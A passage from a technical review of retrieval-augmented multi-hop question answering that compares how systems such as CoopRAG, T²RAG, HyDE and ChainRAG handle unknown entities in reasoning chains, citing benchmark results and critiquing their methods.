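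In their example from Wikipedia, the question is where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The chain has three placeholders:

- y1 is the result of searching Wikipedia for the film's director.
- y2 is the person's name that a program extracts from y1.
- y3 is the result of searching for where in New York y2 is based.

These placeholders stand for tool outputs, so y1 and y3 are articles and only y2 is a name. The model has to learn what each tool returns as well as how to break down the question.

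Suitable training data was hard to get. Gao and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the 90,447 training questions of HotpotQA as chains with placeholders. They then ran the searches in each chain and kept it only if every article returned was listed as evidence in HotpotQA. Only 14,361 chains (15.9%) passed, compared with 76.6% for school arithmetic, where a program could solve the equations.

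The strict check keeps bad chains out of the training data, but it also rejects a good chain if the search engine returns the wrong article. The pass rate was 31% for questions that compare two things and 12% for questions that go through a bridge entity. The training data therefore over-represents comparisons and questions that suit the search engine.

### Counting question marks

Gong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Chunks and Graphs*, introduced T²RAG, which uses the number of placeholders in a triple to decide what to do with it. The model breaks the question into triples with a question mark for each unknown, and T²RAG sorts them into three groups:

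| Question marks | Type | What T²RAG does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Resolved | Treats the triple as known and doesn't search for it |
| One | Searchable | Searches with the two parts it has |
| Two or more | Fuzzy | Waits until other triples supply a missing part |

In a run that Gong and colleagues print in full, the model has to compare when the directors of two films were born. For one film, it writes the triple (*God's Gift to Women*, is directed by, ?DirectorA), which is searchable, and (?DirectorA, was born in, ?birthYearA), which is fuzzy. The first search identifies the director as Michael Curtiz, and the second triple becomes searchable because it now has only one gap.

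The counting rule shows why CoopRAG's unnecessary marks could delay retrieval. In the film question, its model produced (UNCERTAIN, was directed by, UNCERTAIN), a triple that T²RAG would have to set aside. If the model had kept the film's title, T²RAG could have searched for the director at once.

The rule's weakness is that it never checks triples without question marks. The prompt calls for "?" in place of "unknown entities", but it's unclear whether this means entities that the question doesn't name or entities that the model can't supply from its training. The model may well fill in the wrong director's name, and T²RAG will then count the triple as resolved, just as if the name were correct.

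It's unclear how often this happens. Gong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort 775 wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 12.7% to hallucination, although the paper's main text gives 2%. Neither figure measures how many of the false names came from the planning stage.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares asking the model, as CoopRAG does, with FLARE's token probabilities and with leaving every unknown open.

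| Rule | What it needs from the model | Knowledge it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | An accurate report of its own doubt | Names that the model knows but marks anyway | The model writes a false name without a mark |
| Use token probabilities | Visible probabilities that are lower when it is wrong | Facts that it could have worded in several ways | The model gives a false name a high probability |
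| Leave every unknown open | A sound plan, learned from examples or training | Every name it remembers, right or wrong | The plan is wrong, or a remembered name slips in |

None of these papers tests all three rules with the same model, retriever and questions, so their scores can't show which is best. The film question at least makes the trade-offs concrete. With numbered placeholders, the model would write something like this:

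1. (*45 Calibre Echo*, director, #1)
2. (*Bons Baisers de Hong Kong*, director, #2)
3. (#1, date of death, #3)
4. (#2, date of death, #4)

This chain contains no false dates or mistaken identities, but it also omits the names of both directors, which the model could have supplied correctly. A system using it has to search for the directors first and then for the dates. CoopRAG needs only one search because its query already contains both names.

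Leaving everything open amounts to a confidence threshold of 100%. By the earlier rule of thumb, that makes sense only if a wrong name does far more harm than a correct one does good, or if the model is wrong so often that its memory is of little use. The more often a model recalls names correctly, the more useful names this approach discards.

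## Searching with a gap instead of a guess

A retriever ranks documents using whatever text it gets, even if some names are missing. Anyone building a system that leaves gaps therefore has to decide whether to include the mark in the query or send only the words around it.

### What the retriever receives

CoopRAG keeps the mark in its search query. Its retriever uses an encoder, a small language model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing what the text is about. Ko and colleagues compute an embedding for every document in advance. When a question comes in, the encoder turns the whole unrolled question, including every UNCERTAIN and FILL, into a single embedding. CoopRAG then ranks the documents by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

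A second stage reranks the best matches by comparing individual tokens. For each token in the query, it finds the most similar token in the document, and it averages these matches over the query:

score(*U*, *D*) = ω × average<sub>*i*</sub> ( max<sub>*j*</sub> ⟨**q**<sub>*i*</sub>, **d**<sub>*j*</sub>⟩ )

Here **q**<sub>*i*</sub> and **d**<sub>*j*</sub> are the embeddings of single tokens in the query *U* and the document *D*, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. The weight ω depends on how much the match between the two texts changes from an earlier layer of the encoder to the last one. The tokens of UNCERTAIN count towards the average like any others. They probably match most documents about equally well, so they dilute the score but don't favour a wrong document the way a false name might.

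An encoder that had never seen such queries might treat the mark as the ordinary English word and favour documents about doubt. Ko and colleagues reduce this risk by fine-tuning the encoder (training it further) on unrolled questions. They pair each question with a document that helps to answer it, *D*<sup>+</sup>, and with others that don't, and then minimise this loss:

−log [ exp(score(*U*, *D*<sup>+</sup>)/τ) / Σ<sub>*D*</sub> exp(score(*U*, *D*)/τ) ]

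The sum runs over all the documents in a training batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much weight the loss gives to documents that score close to the helpful one. The loss falls as the helpful document's score rises above the others. Because the training queries contain marks, the encoder can learn to ignore them, or perhaps learn what kind of document usually fills them.

Gong and colleagues' T²RAG removes the placeholder from a triple and joins the two remaining parts before it searches, so the encoder doesn't need to learn an unfamiliar symbol. For example, the triple (*God's Gift to Women*, is directed by, ?DirectorA) becomes "God's Gift to Women is directed by".

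This works well partly because T²RAG searches short sentences instead of passages. Before any questions arrive, a language model extracts triples from the documents, and T²RAG stores each one as a sentence with a link to its source passage. The query above is nearly identical to a stored sentence such as "God's Gift to Women is directed by Michael Curtiz". But if the extraction missed the fact, no stored sentence will match the query. FLARE also deletes doubtful words, with the small gain described earlier, but it searches ordinary passages.

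### The case for guessing

Many retrieval systems search with a model's guesses on purpose. The best-known method is HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, which Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. A question often looks quite unlike the passage that answers it, and an invented passage may look more like the real one. HyDE works as follows:

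1. A language model receives the question and an instruction to write a paragraph that answers it.
2. The model writes *N* such paragraphs, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*N*</sub>, without looking anything up.
3. An encoder *f* embeds each paragraph and the question *q*, and HyDE averages the results.
4. HyDE retrieves the real documents whose embeddings are closest to that average.

The average is:

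**v** = [ *f*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*(*d*<sub>*N*</sub>) + *f*(*q*) ] / (*N* + 1)

The paragraphs may contain false statements, but Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out most of the wrong details, because an embedding is too small to preserve everything in a paragraph. Averaging the embeddings of several paragraphs may also help. If three paragraphs about Bruce M. Mitchell give different dates of death but all describe him as an American film director, that shared detail may be enough to find his article.

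HyDE improved search results when used with Contriever, an encoder trained without examples of which documents answer which questions. The measure was nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On a set of web searches from 2019, HyDE raised Contriever's score from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100. BM25, a standard method that matches words, scored 50.6. HyDE also improved on Contriever alone in all six of the other English collections tested.

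The gain depended on which model generated the guesses. The score rose to only 48.9 with an 11-billion-parameter model and 53.8 with a 52-billion-parameter model, compared with the 61.3 from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Larger models tend to store more facts, which may explain some of the difference, but these models also differed in their training.

Gao and colleagues then repeated the test with a version of Contriever fine-tuned for this kind of search, which scored 62.1 without HyDE. Guesses from the two smaller models lowered its score to 60.2 and 61.4, and guesses from GPT-3 raised it to 67.4. CoopRAG's encoder is also fine-tuned, so poor guesses may make its retrieval worse too.

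A good guess can be especially useful for multi-hop questions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) gives the example of a HotpotQA question about the borough where the 1918 silent film *The Soul of Buddha* was shot. The question doesn't name the borough, but HyDE's invented passage correctly named Fort Lee, New Jersey, and nDCG@10 rose from 0.22 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model had written UNCERTAIN in place of Fort Lee, the query would have lacked its most useful name.

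In another run on the same question, one of HyDE's three passages contained a hallucination, which added noise to the search. In the paper's wider tests, HyDE improved results slightly in a setup with a reranker and worsened them very slightly in one without. A reranker can remove bad results if it compares them with the original question. But CoopRAG's reranker uses the same unrolled question as its first search, so a false name could cause errors in both stages.

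### Guesses about unfamiliar subjects

HyDE's defence of false details is most convincing when the model knows roughly what the right document contains. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They sorted questions by whether Llama 3 8B answered them correctly, then had the model expand every question by writing a passage that answers it. The table shows how much this changed Contriever's nDCG@10, in points out of 100.

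| Questions | Model didn't know the answer | Model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | −10.0 | −1.9 |

The passages did worse in every row on questions the model couldn't answer. Those questions weren't harder to search for. On NaturalQuestions, Contriever without expansion scored 41.7 on them and 39.8 on the questions the model could answer. But on the last two datasets, the passages made retrieval worse even when the model could answer, so missing knowledge can't be the only problem.

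The results also depended on the retriever. With BM25, passages raised the NaturalQuestions score by 7.4 points even when the model didn't know the answer. This may be because BM25 matches words and a short question contains few of them, so related vocabulary helps even if the central name is wrong.

Abe and colleagues also had a model reword the question, which requires less knowledge than writing a passage. On the NaturalQuestions items that Llama couldn't answer, rewording raised Contriever's score by 0.6 points, and generated passages lowered it by 2.3. But on the unfamiliar MS MARCO searches, rewording lowered Contriever's score by 7.1 points. CoopRAG's sub-questions resemble rewordings when they describe a person without naming them, while its chain is more like a generated passage because it asserts facts.

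In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) questioned whether HyDE's success comes from guessing. They suspected that models were often repeating facts they had seen in training. They tested seven models on fact-checking, where a system has to find evidence for or against a claim, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each generated passage contained a statement that followed from the reference evidence.

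When GPT-4o-mini also wrote the passages, such a statement appeared in 83.5% of HyDE's passages for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and in 59.1% of those for SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The table gives Recall@5.

| Search | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever without HyDE, all claims | 26.8 | 55.1 |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3 | 61.2 |
| HyDE, passage contained known evidence | 40.0 | 68.4 |
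| HyDE, passage did not | 23.4 | 50.8 |

On average, HyDE beat the plain search only when the passage already contained some of the evidence. Yoon and colleagues call this knowledge leakage and argue that it may inflate scores on these benchmarks. The last row covers only the claims where the model failed to produce the evidence. These claims may be harder to search for even without HyDE, so the result doesn't prove that passages without any of the evidence did harm.

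Leakage isn't necessarily a problem when searching Wikipedia, because a model can reasonably use its memory of an article to find it. It matters more when searching a company's private files or last week's news. CoopRAG has the same limitation, because the names it leaves unmarked in a chain also come from the model's memory. On unfamiliar documents, a model that marked its uncertain steps correctly would mark nearly everything, so the chain would add little to the question.

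*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that newer models still rely on their memory when they search. It studies search agents, which are models that issue many queries in turn and read the results. More than half of the agents' queries drew their key information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document, though some of these were probably sensible inferences rather than bad guesses.

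The paper also introduces 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every agent answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. With search, the agents scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on an older test called BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort on both sets. Unlike these agents, CoopRAG's basic version searches only once, so it can't try another query if the first one fails.

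### Harm that isn't caused by false facts

A generated query can fail even if everything in it is true. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which describes an AI system for astrophysics research, reports that HyDE made the system worse at ranking the right paper when only one paper was needed. The paper suggests this happened because HyDE wrote text resembling an abstract, while the system was searching passages from the body of papers. Marking uncertain names would not fix this mismatch in style.

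The way a system combines the guess with the question also matters. Sun (2026), in *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, kept the generated text the same and changed only how it entered the search. Sun's method, AnchorQE, embeds the question *q* and the generated text *d* separately and mixes the results, which can be written as:

**v** = (1 − λ) *f*(*q*) + λ *f*(*d*)

A low λ limits the damage from a bad guess. AnchorQE improved retrieval by up to 12.89% over common methods that search with the generated text alone or join it to the question. CoopRAG joins its texts, so the joining might cause some of the harm from a guessed chain. Giving the chain a lower weight might reduce that harm without marking uncertain steps.

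This approach could be harder to use for multi-hop questions. AnchorQE gives the generated text a high weight only if it agrees with the documents that the original question retrieves. But a correct bridge entity such as Fort Lee is useful because it leads to a document that the question alone might miss, so the method could give too little weight to the guesses that help most. Sun's abstract reports no test on multi-hop questions.

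### What a missing name costs

Leaving a name out of a search query can do as much damage as getting it wrong. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, call this being "lost in retrieval". In their example, a model had to find the hometown of the novelist who wrote about a male roe deer. It split the question in two, and the second part was "What was the home city of this author?" A search for that returned a text about J. K. Rowling, and the model answered Yate, her birthplace. The right answer is Vienna, the home city of Felix Salten, who wrote *Bambi*.

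A missing name also gives the remaining words more influence over the search. Another question asks in which region of S-Fone's home country John Phan was born. S-Fone is a Vietnamese mobile operator. The second sub-question was "In which region of S-Fone is this place located?" S-Fone was the only name left, so the search returned a text about the company. When Zhu and colleagues' system, ChainRAG, replaced "this place" with "Da Nang, Vietnam", the search found the right region, the South Central Coast.

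ChainRAG answers a sub-question from retrieved text, then uses the answer to fill in the missing name in the next one. The table shows Recall@2 for the first two sub-questions and for the second one after rewriting.

| Query | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 54.7 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| Second sub-question, original wording | 49.2 | 40.9 | 49.9 |
| Second sub-question, rewritten | 61.8 | 58.8 | 54.3 |

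Rewriting improved recall by 4 to 18 points, with the largest gain on MuSiQue. This supports using names, but the names came from an earlier search, so it doesn't show that a name guessed from memory would have helped as much. ChainRAG has to work through the sub-questions in order, while CoopRAG can search for all the documents at once.

A gap should usually harm retrieval less in CoopRAG than in a system that searches with each sub-question separately. In the film question, for example, every name that the surplus marks replaced still appeared elsewhere in the query, and the four necessary articles were the top four results. The fifth was *Won in the Clouds*, another film Mitchell directed.

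### Guessed and marked chains compared

Two tests by Ko and colleagues show how the search changes as the query grows. One added sub-questions and a marked chain to the original question. The other compared the full system with a version without UNCERTAIN marks. The full system scored the same in both tests, so the table below combines their Recall@2 scores.

| Query | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
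|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 71.6 | 43.7 | 71.5 |
| Question and sub-questions | 80.3 | 51.6 | 77.7 |
| Question, sub-questions and guessed chain | 86.9 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| Question, sub-questions and marked chain | 88.1 | 59.6 | 80.4 |

Adding a guessed chain to the sub-questions raised recall by 6.6 points on HotpotQA and 3.6 on MuSiQue, but lowered it by 3.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The marked chain gave higher recall than either alternative on all three datasets, beating the guessed chain by 1.2 points on HotpotQA, 4.4 on MuSiQue and 6.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

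Ko and colleagues don't explain why guessing did harm on 2WikiMultihopQA. Perhaps the models guessed wrongly more often because the dataset's questions often involve obscure people, such as the two film directors. By the earlier rule of thumb, the harm from wrong names would then have outweighed the benefit of right ones. Checking the guessed names against the dataset's reference triples would test this.

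On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, most of the improvement came from the extra text rather than from marking uncertain steps. On HotpotQA, the full query raised recall by 16.5 points over the question alone, and a guessed chain raised it by 15.3. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the full query raised recall by 8.9 points, and 6.6 of those points came from replacing the guessed chain with a marked one.

The 1.2-point difference on HotpotQA is small enough to doubt, because the full system's scores vary by nearly as much within the paper. Elsewhere it scores 88.8 on HotpotQA and 81.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which is 0.7 and 1.0 points higher than in the table. The differences on the other two datasets are harder to dismiss.

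The marked and unmarked runs may also differ in more than the uncertainty marks, since both printed examples of unmarked runs have a guessed answer in place of FILL. If that was typical, some of the harm came from guessed answers, which a system could leave out of the query without asking the model about its confidence.

A version that left every unknown blank would help separate the value of the plan from the value of the remembered names. If it scored close to 88.1 on HotpotQA, the names the model was confident about would be adding little. Neither test includes such a version, or one that deletes the marks before searching, as T²RAG does.

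### The Castricum search

The question about who was in charge of the place where Castricum is located shows how badly a guessed chain can mislead a search. Answering the question requires two documents, the articles on Castricum and North Holland. The table lists the first five results for each chain.

| Rank | With the marked chain | With the guessed chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Castricum | Castricum |
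| 2 | North Holland | "Forged from the Love of Liberty", a national anthem |
| 3 | Dutch Republic | *The Last Supper* by Andrea del Castagno |
| 4 | Dutch Republic (another passage) | Galicia, in Spain |
| 5 | Capital of the Netherlands | Saint Peter |

Recall@2 was 100% with the marked chain and 50% with the guessed one, and both figures stay the same when all five results are counted. The North Holland article gives the King's Commissioner as Johan Remkes, which is the reference answer. His name does not appear in the passages that Ko and colleagues print from the search with the guessed chain.

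The passage on Galicia mentions Roman legions and the one on Saint Peter mentions Nero, so both fit the guessed chain about a Roman camp. The other two results seem to match only in spelling. Patrick S. Castagne wrote the anthem and Andrea del Castagno painted *The Last Supper*. Encoders often split unfamiliar names into pieces that other names share.

Ko and colleagues report one set of sub-questions for both runs. If both searches used them, the second query also included the correct province and office, North Holland and its King's Commissioner, but the search still missed the article. A false reasoning chain can apparently outweigh correct information in the same query.

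This is good evidence against searching with a false chain, but weak evidence for marking uncertain steps, because the marked run also had the better plan. The places and the office in the marked chain appear in the article the model needed to find. If the model had guessed a previous commissioner instead of writing UNCERTAIN, the unchanged rest of the query would probably still have found the article. A fairer test would keep the plan fixed and change only whether the model guesses the name or writes UNCERTAIN.

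### A trained retriever and small collections

CoopRAG's results depend heavily on training the retriever. Without fine-tuning, its Recall@2 was 73.9 on HotpotQA, 45.9 on MuSiQue and 64.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Fine-tuning raised these scores by about 14 to 16 points, much more than replacing guesses with marks did. Adding UNCERTAIN to queries for an ordinary search engine may therefore help less, or not at all.

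The paper doesn't specify whether the version with guessed chains had its own fine-tuned encoder. If it used the one trained on marked queries, the comparison favoured the marked version, because the encoder would have been less suited to guessed chains.

The collections were also small, with 9,811 documents for HotpotQA, 11,656 for MuSiQue and 6,119 for 2WikiMultihopQA. Each test used 1,000 questions. The Wikipedia collection in Yoon and colleagues' FEVER test has about 5.4 million documents. A small collection may hide some of the harm from guessing, because a wrong name can't retrieve an article that isn't in the collection. A search of all of Wikipedia with the guessed Castricum chain, for example, would probably have returned Nero's own article.

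Marked queries also work less well in larger collections. When Ko and colleagues increased the number of Wikipedia documents from 10,000 to 60,000, CoopRAG's retrieval score fell from 96.8 to 56.8. Two competing systems, HippoRAG2 and HopRAG, fell further, to 33.2 and 38.9. CoopRAG kept its lead, but the test didn't include a version with guessed chains, so it's unclear how much of that lead came from the marks.

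## Filling the gaps

After a search with the incomplete chain returns documents, the model has to replace the marks with names and dates. CoopRAG fills every gap in one pass. Other systems fill one gap, use the new name in the next search, and repeat until no gaps remain.

### One pass through the documents

Ko and colleagues give the language model the question, the sub-questions, the incomplete chain and the top documents. The model replaces every UNCERTAIN and the final FILL with a value and returns the completed chain. A further call generates the answer from this chain and the same documents. The table shows what the model filled in for the question about which film's director died later.

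| Step | Value the model filled in | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *Bons Baisers de Hong Kong*, Yvan Chiffre | Article on the film |
| 3 | Bruce M. Mitchell, September 26, 1952 | Article on Mitchell |
| 4 | 27 September 2016 | Article on Chiffre |
| 5 | Yvan Chiffre | Comparison of the two dates |

The two dates have different formats because the prompt requires the model to copy the documents' exact words, and dates are written differently in the two articles. Copying makes a value easy to trace to its source. It also suits exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a correct date in another format. But the model couldn't copy the value in step 5, because it isn't in any document. The model had to compare the dates itself to find which director died later, and in the final call it replaced the director's name with the title of his film.

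A copied value can still be the wrong one. The second triple, with both ends blank, would also have fitted *Won in the Clouds*, the other Mitchell film in the search results. The triple would then have been true but no help in answering the question. The model presumably avoided this by using the question and sub-questions.

A more serious problem is that the prompt gives the model no way to mark a value as still unknown. The model has to replace every placeholder, whether or not the documents contain the answer. If the search had missed the article on Mitchell, the remaining documents would still have contained plenty of dates, such as Chiffre's date of birth, and the model might have copied one of those. The wrong date would look as well supported as the correct one because it also appears in a document.

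Missing documents are common on harder questions. CoopRAG's best Recall@5 on MuSiQue is 75.7, so about a quarter of the needed documents are missing from the first five results. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, only about 3% are missing. Ko and colleagues don't report how often the model fills a gap wrongly.

It's also unclear what happens to false names that the model didn't mark. The prompt calls the model a "Triple Verification agent", but its instructions mainly cover replacing placeholders and adding missing triples. One line requires the completed chain to use only words from the documents. Taken strictly, that rule would also cover an unmarked false date, but a model could easily apply it only to the gaps.

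### One call or two

CoopRAG could save a call by having the model fill in the chain and answer the question in the same response. Ko and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with four models. The table shows exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference answer.

| Model | EM, one call | EM, two calls | F1, one call | F1, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
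| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.9 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.1 | 64.7 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| o3 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

The second call added 5.5 points of exact match for the smallest model but only 0.9 for OpenAI's o3, whose F1 fell slightly. On 1,000 questions, 0.9 points is a difference of nine questions, which could easily be chance. The 1.6-point gain for GPT-4o-mini is also uncertain, because it would be 2.5 points using the 65.6 that the paper reports elsewhere for the two-call version.

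Ko and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to do both tasks at once. The pattern may also arise because o3 writes out extended reasoning before it answers, which could let it complete the chain within a single call. Most leading models now reason this way, so the separate filling call probably helps them little.

### Searching again when something is missing

Ko and colleagues also built a version of CoopRAG that can search more than once, using a method called KeyExtract. The model picks the most useful sentence from the retrieved documents, then answers the question if it can. Otherwise it must output "False", and the system adds the chosen sentence to the query and searches again. The model's output can therefore show that something is missing, which the filling prompt doesn't allow.

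With GPT-4o-mini, this raised Recall@2 on MuSiQue from 59.6 to 64.5. Exact match improved less, from 52.3 to 53.8 on MuSiQue, from 65.6 to 66.7 on HotpotQA and from 71.7 to 72.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. One reason may be that the single search already finds most of the needed information, because its query includes the names the model could supply.

### Filling one gap to find the next

Repeated searches can help more when a system starts without those names. Gong and colleagues' T²RAG searches in rounds, each time using the triples that have a single gap. The model then fills what gaps it can from the matching stored triples and their source passages. The process stops when no gaps remain, when the model has nothing new to search with, or after three rounds.

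One of their examples is the question "Who is the child of the performer of Me And Bobby McGee?" The model writes two triples:

- (Me And Bobby McGee, performer, ?performer)
- (?performer, child, ?child)

Only the first triple is ready for a search, and that search identifies the performer as the country singer Roger Miller. The second triple then becomes (Roger Miller, child, ?child), and T²RAG searches for "Roger Miller child". It finds a passage about his son Dean Miller and answers "Dean Miller".

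The example also shows that later searches depend on the first value. Many people have recorded this song, and the best-known version is by Janis Joplin, who had no children. If the model had filled the first gap with her name, the second search could not have succeeded. T²RAG only adds to its list of completed triples, so it cannot go back and try another performer.

Two competing systems failed on this question. HippoRAG answered that the information was not specified. IRCoT, which alternates between writing a reasoning step and searching, found the performer but stopped after one failed search for the child. Gong and colleagues say that T²RAG succeeded because an empty slot forces it to keep searching. But in their pseudocode, T²RAG drops a triple from the search list after one attempt unless the model lists it again. The empty slot may have helped mainly by specifying what to search for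 next.

One round can also fill several gaps. In the example question about which of two film directors was born first, the initial search happened to return an article on Edith Carlmar, so the model filled in her name and year of birth together. Only Michael Curtiz's year needed a second search. T²RAG averaged 1.7 rounds on 2WikiMultihopQA with its standard settings. It makes one call to plan, one per round and one to answer, or about 3.7 calls per question, compared with three for CoopRAG.

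*MDER-DR* (Campi, Pinciroli Vago and colleagues, 2026) fills gaps in a fixed order instead of counting them. For the question "Who was the wife of the king of Ithaca?", the model writes the triples (Ithaca, HAS_KING, X) and (X, HAS_WIFE, Y). The system finds a value for X, puts it into every triple that contains X, and moves on to Y. It takes these values from short summaries of each person or place, which a language model wrote before any questions arrived. A summary of Odysseus can mention his wife even if that fact came from a different document. But an error in a summary, or a wrong value for X, would carry over into every later triple that uses it.

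### What the extra rounds contribute

Gong and colleagues tested T²RAG with parts removed. PopQA, in the first column, consists of simple questions about a single fact.

| Version | PopQA (EM) | 2WikiMultihopQA (EM) | MuSiQue (EM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56.0 | 66.0 | 33.0 |
| One round only | 54.8 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Stored triples without their source passages | 41.1 | 62.0 | 21.6 |

Limiting the system to one round cut the MuSiQue score by more than half but hardly affected the PopQA score. This makes sense if later rounds mostly help the system follow one fact to the next. The single-round version also read fewer passages, which may explain part of the drop. The last row shows that the model needs the original text to fill gaps well, since an extracted triple often leaves out the relevant detail.

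The limit of three rounds may be too low for the longest questions. On MuSiQue questions with two or three hops, T²RAG beat HippoRAG2, which searches a network of linked facts, by more than four points in exact match. On four-hop questions, T²RAG scored 14.5 and HippoRAG2 scored 22.3. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the advantages of a linked network. But a straight chain of four unknowns needs four rounds unless one search fills two gaps, so T²RAG may also have run out of rounds on some questions.

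The T²RAG paper also compares questions where the system filled every gap with those where some gaps remained. On 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 was 76 for the first group and 53 for the second. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that filling all the gaps is "the key to success". An easy question about a well-documented person is more likely to end up with a complete chain and to get a correct answer for other reasons. To measure the effect of filling gaps, researchers would have to supply or withhold particular values for the same questions.

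An F1 of 53 is surprisingly high for incomplete chains. Some of the gaps probably didn't need filling, and the model may have answered other questions from memory. The final prompt calls for a single fact and doesn't give the model the option of saying that the chain is incomplete. So a user can't tell from the answer whether T²RAG filled all the gaps, even though the system has a record of them.

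A completed chain can also contain wrong values. When Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed T²RAG's wrong answers on MuSiQue, it attributed 46% to T²RAG filling a gap wrongly after the search had found the right information, 31% to missing information, and 10% to a wrong final answer from a correct chain. These labels are one model's judgement, but they suggest that filling gaps causes more errors than searching.

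Working in rounds can also lower accuracy if the searches are poor. When Gong and colleagues ran the same procedure on ordinary passages instead of stored triples, exact match fell from 58.7 to 18.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 35.2 to 10.4 on MuSiQue. A plain system that searched once with the original question scored 53.1 and 31.2. A short query such as "Roger Miller child" often failed to match a long passage, and the process then stopped early because the next triple still had two gaps. CoopRAG is less prone to this problem because its one query contains the whole question, and Ko and colleagues trained their encoder on such queries.

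### Memory, text or a database

A system can also look for a missing value outside the documents. Su and colleagues compared three sources: the model's own memory, a text collection, and Wikidata, a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as triples). Their system works through the chain from left to right and handles each source differently.

- **Knowledge graph:** The system matches the name and relation in a triple to entries in Wikidata and looks up the missing value. For (*24 Hours*, director, #3), it finds Marion Gering.
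- **Text:** The model rewrites the triple as a simple question, such as which country the Bahamas Securities Exchange is in. The system retrieves documents for that question, and the model answers from them.
- **Memory:** The model fills in whatever is left.

If the first source has no answer, the system tries the next one. This improves on CoopRAG's single pass, where the model has to find a value in the documents it has. But memory is the last source and has to fill every remaining gap, so the system still never reports a gap to the user.

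The table shows exact match for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Every row includes memory as a last resort. Bamboogle is a set of 125 two-hop questions, with a Google search as the text source.

| Sources, in order of use | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 46 | 24 | 42 |
| Text, then memory | 62 | 39 | 57 |
| Graph, then memory | 81 | 28 | 40 |
| Graph, text, then memory | 82 | 39 | 54 |
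| Text, graph, then memory | 73 | 40 | 54 |

The best source depends on where the questions came from. Ho and colleagues used Wikidata to build 2WikiMultihopQA, so it's not surprising that Wikidata lookups work so well there. On MuSiQue, the graph improved on memory alone by only 4 points, while text improved on it by 15. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to how well a knowledge graph would do on questions people ask in everyday use.

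The search order also matters. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching text before the graph lowered the score from 82 to 73, probably because the system keeps the first value it finds, so a wrong name from a document prevents a correct lookup in Wikidata. CoopRAG might have a similar problem if it combined several sources without a way to settle disagreements between them.

Even the scores in the first row are better than those from ordinary prompting. Without a chain, the same model scored 33 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 14 on MuSiQue. Planning with placeholders and then filling them from memory raised these scores to 46 and 24. Outside sources helped more. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that used all three scored 65 on 2WikiMultihopQA, well above the 70-billion-parameter model working from memory.

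In the sample of wrong answers that Su and colleagues checked by hand, faulty chains were not the main problem on either dataset.

| Cause | 2WikiMultihopQA (37 errors) | MuSiQue (50 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in different words | 78% | 22% |
| Failure to find or use the right information | 19% | 52% |
| Faulty chain | 3% | 26% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, only about 8 of the 37 answers that exact match marked wrong were actually wrong. Most of the others differed from the reference answer only in form, such as "1" instead of "one". Exact match therefore understates how well the system filled the gaps in that dataset. On MuSiQue, bad filling caused twice as many errors as bad planning, which fits Gong and colleagues' results for T²RAG.

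### Training a model to fill gaps by searching

The systems described so far use prompts to get a model to fill gaps. *MASKSEARCH* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do it. The researchers had a language model pick out names, dates, numbers and technical terms in Wikipedia paragraphs. They then hid one to four of these in each paragraph and trained a model to restore them with a search tool. The original paragraph supplies the correct answers, so the researchers could make as many exercises as they wanted without writing questions.

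Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. A group of prompted models produced the first examples by planning, searching and reviewing the results, and the researchers kept only the runs that restored every hidden item. They then trained a model on these runs and used it to produce more, up to 10 million examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives half its reward for following the format and half for restoring the hidden text.

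After this first stage, Wu and colleagues trained the models on HotpotQA questions. The table compares them with models that had only the HotpotQA stage, using reinforcement learning throughout. The scores show token recall, the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer, averaged over six sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA training only | Gap-filling first, then HotpotQA |
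|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.7 | 71.0 |

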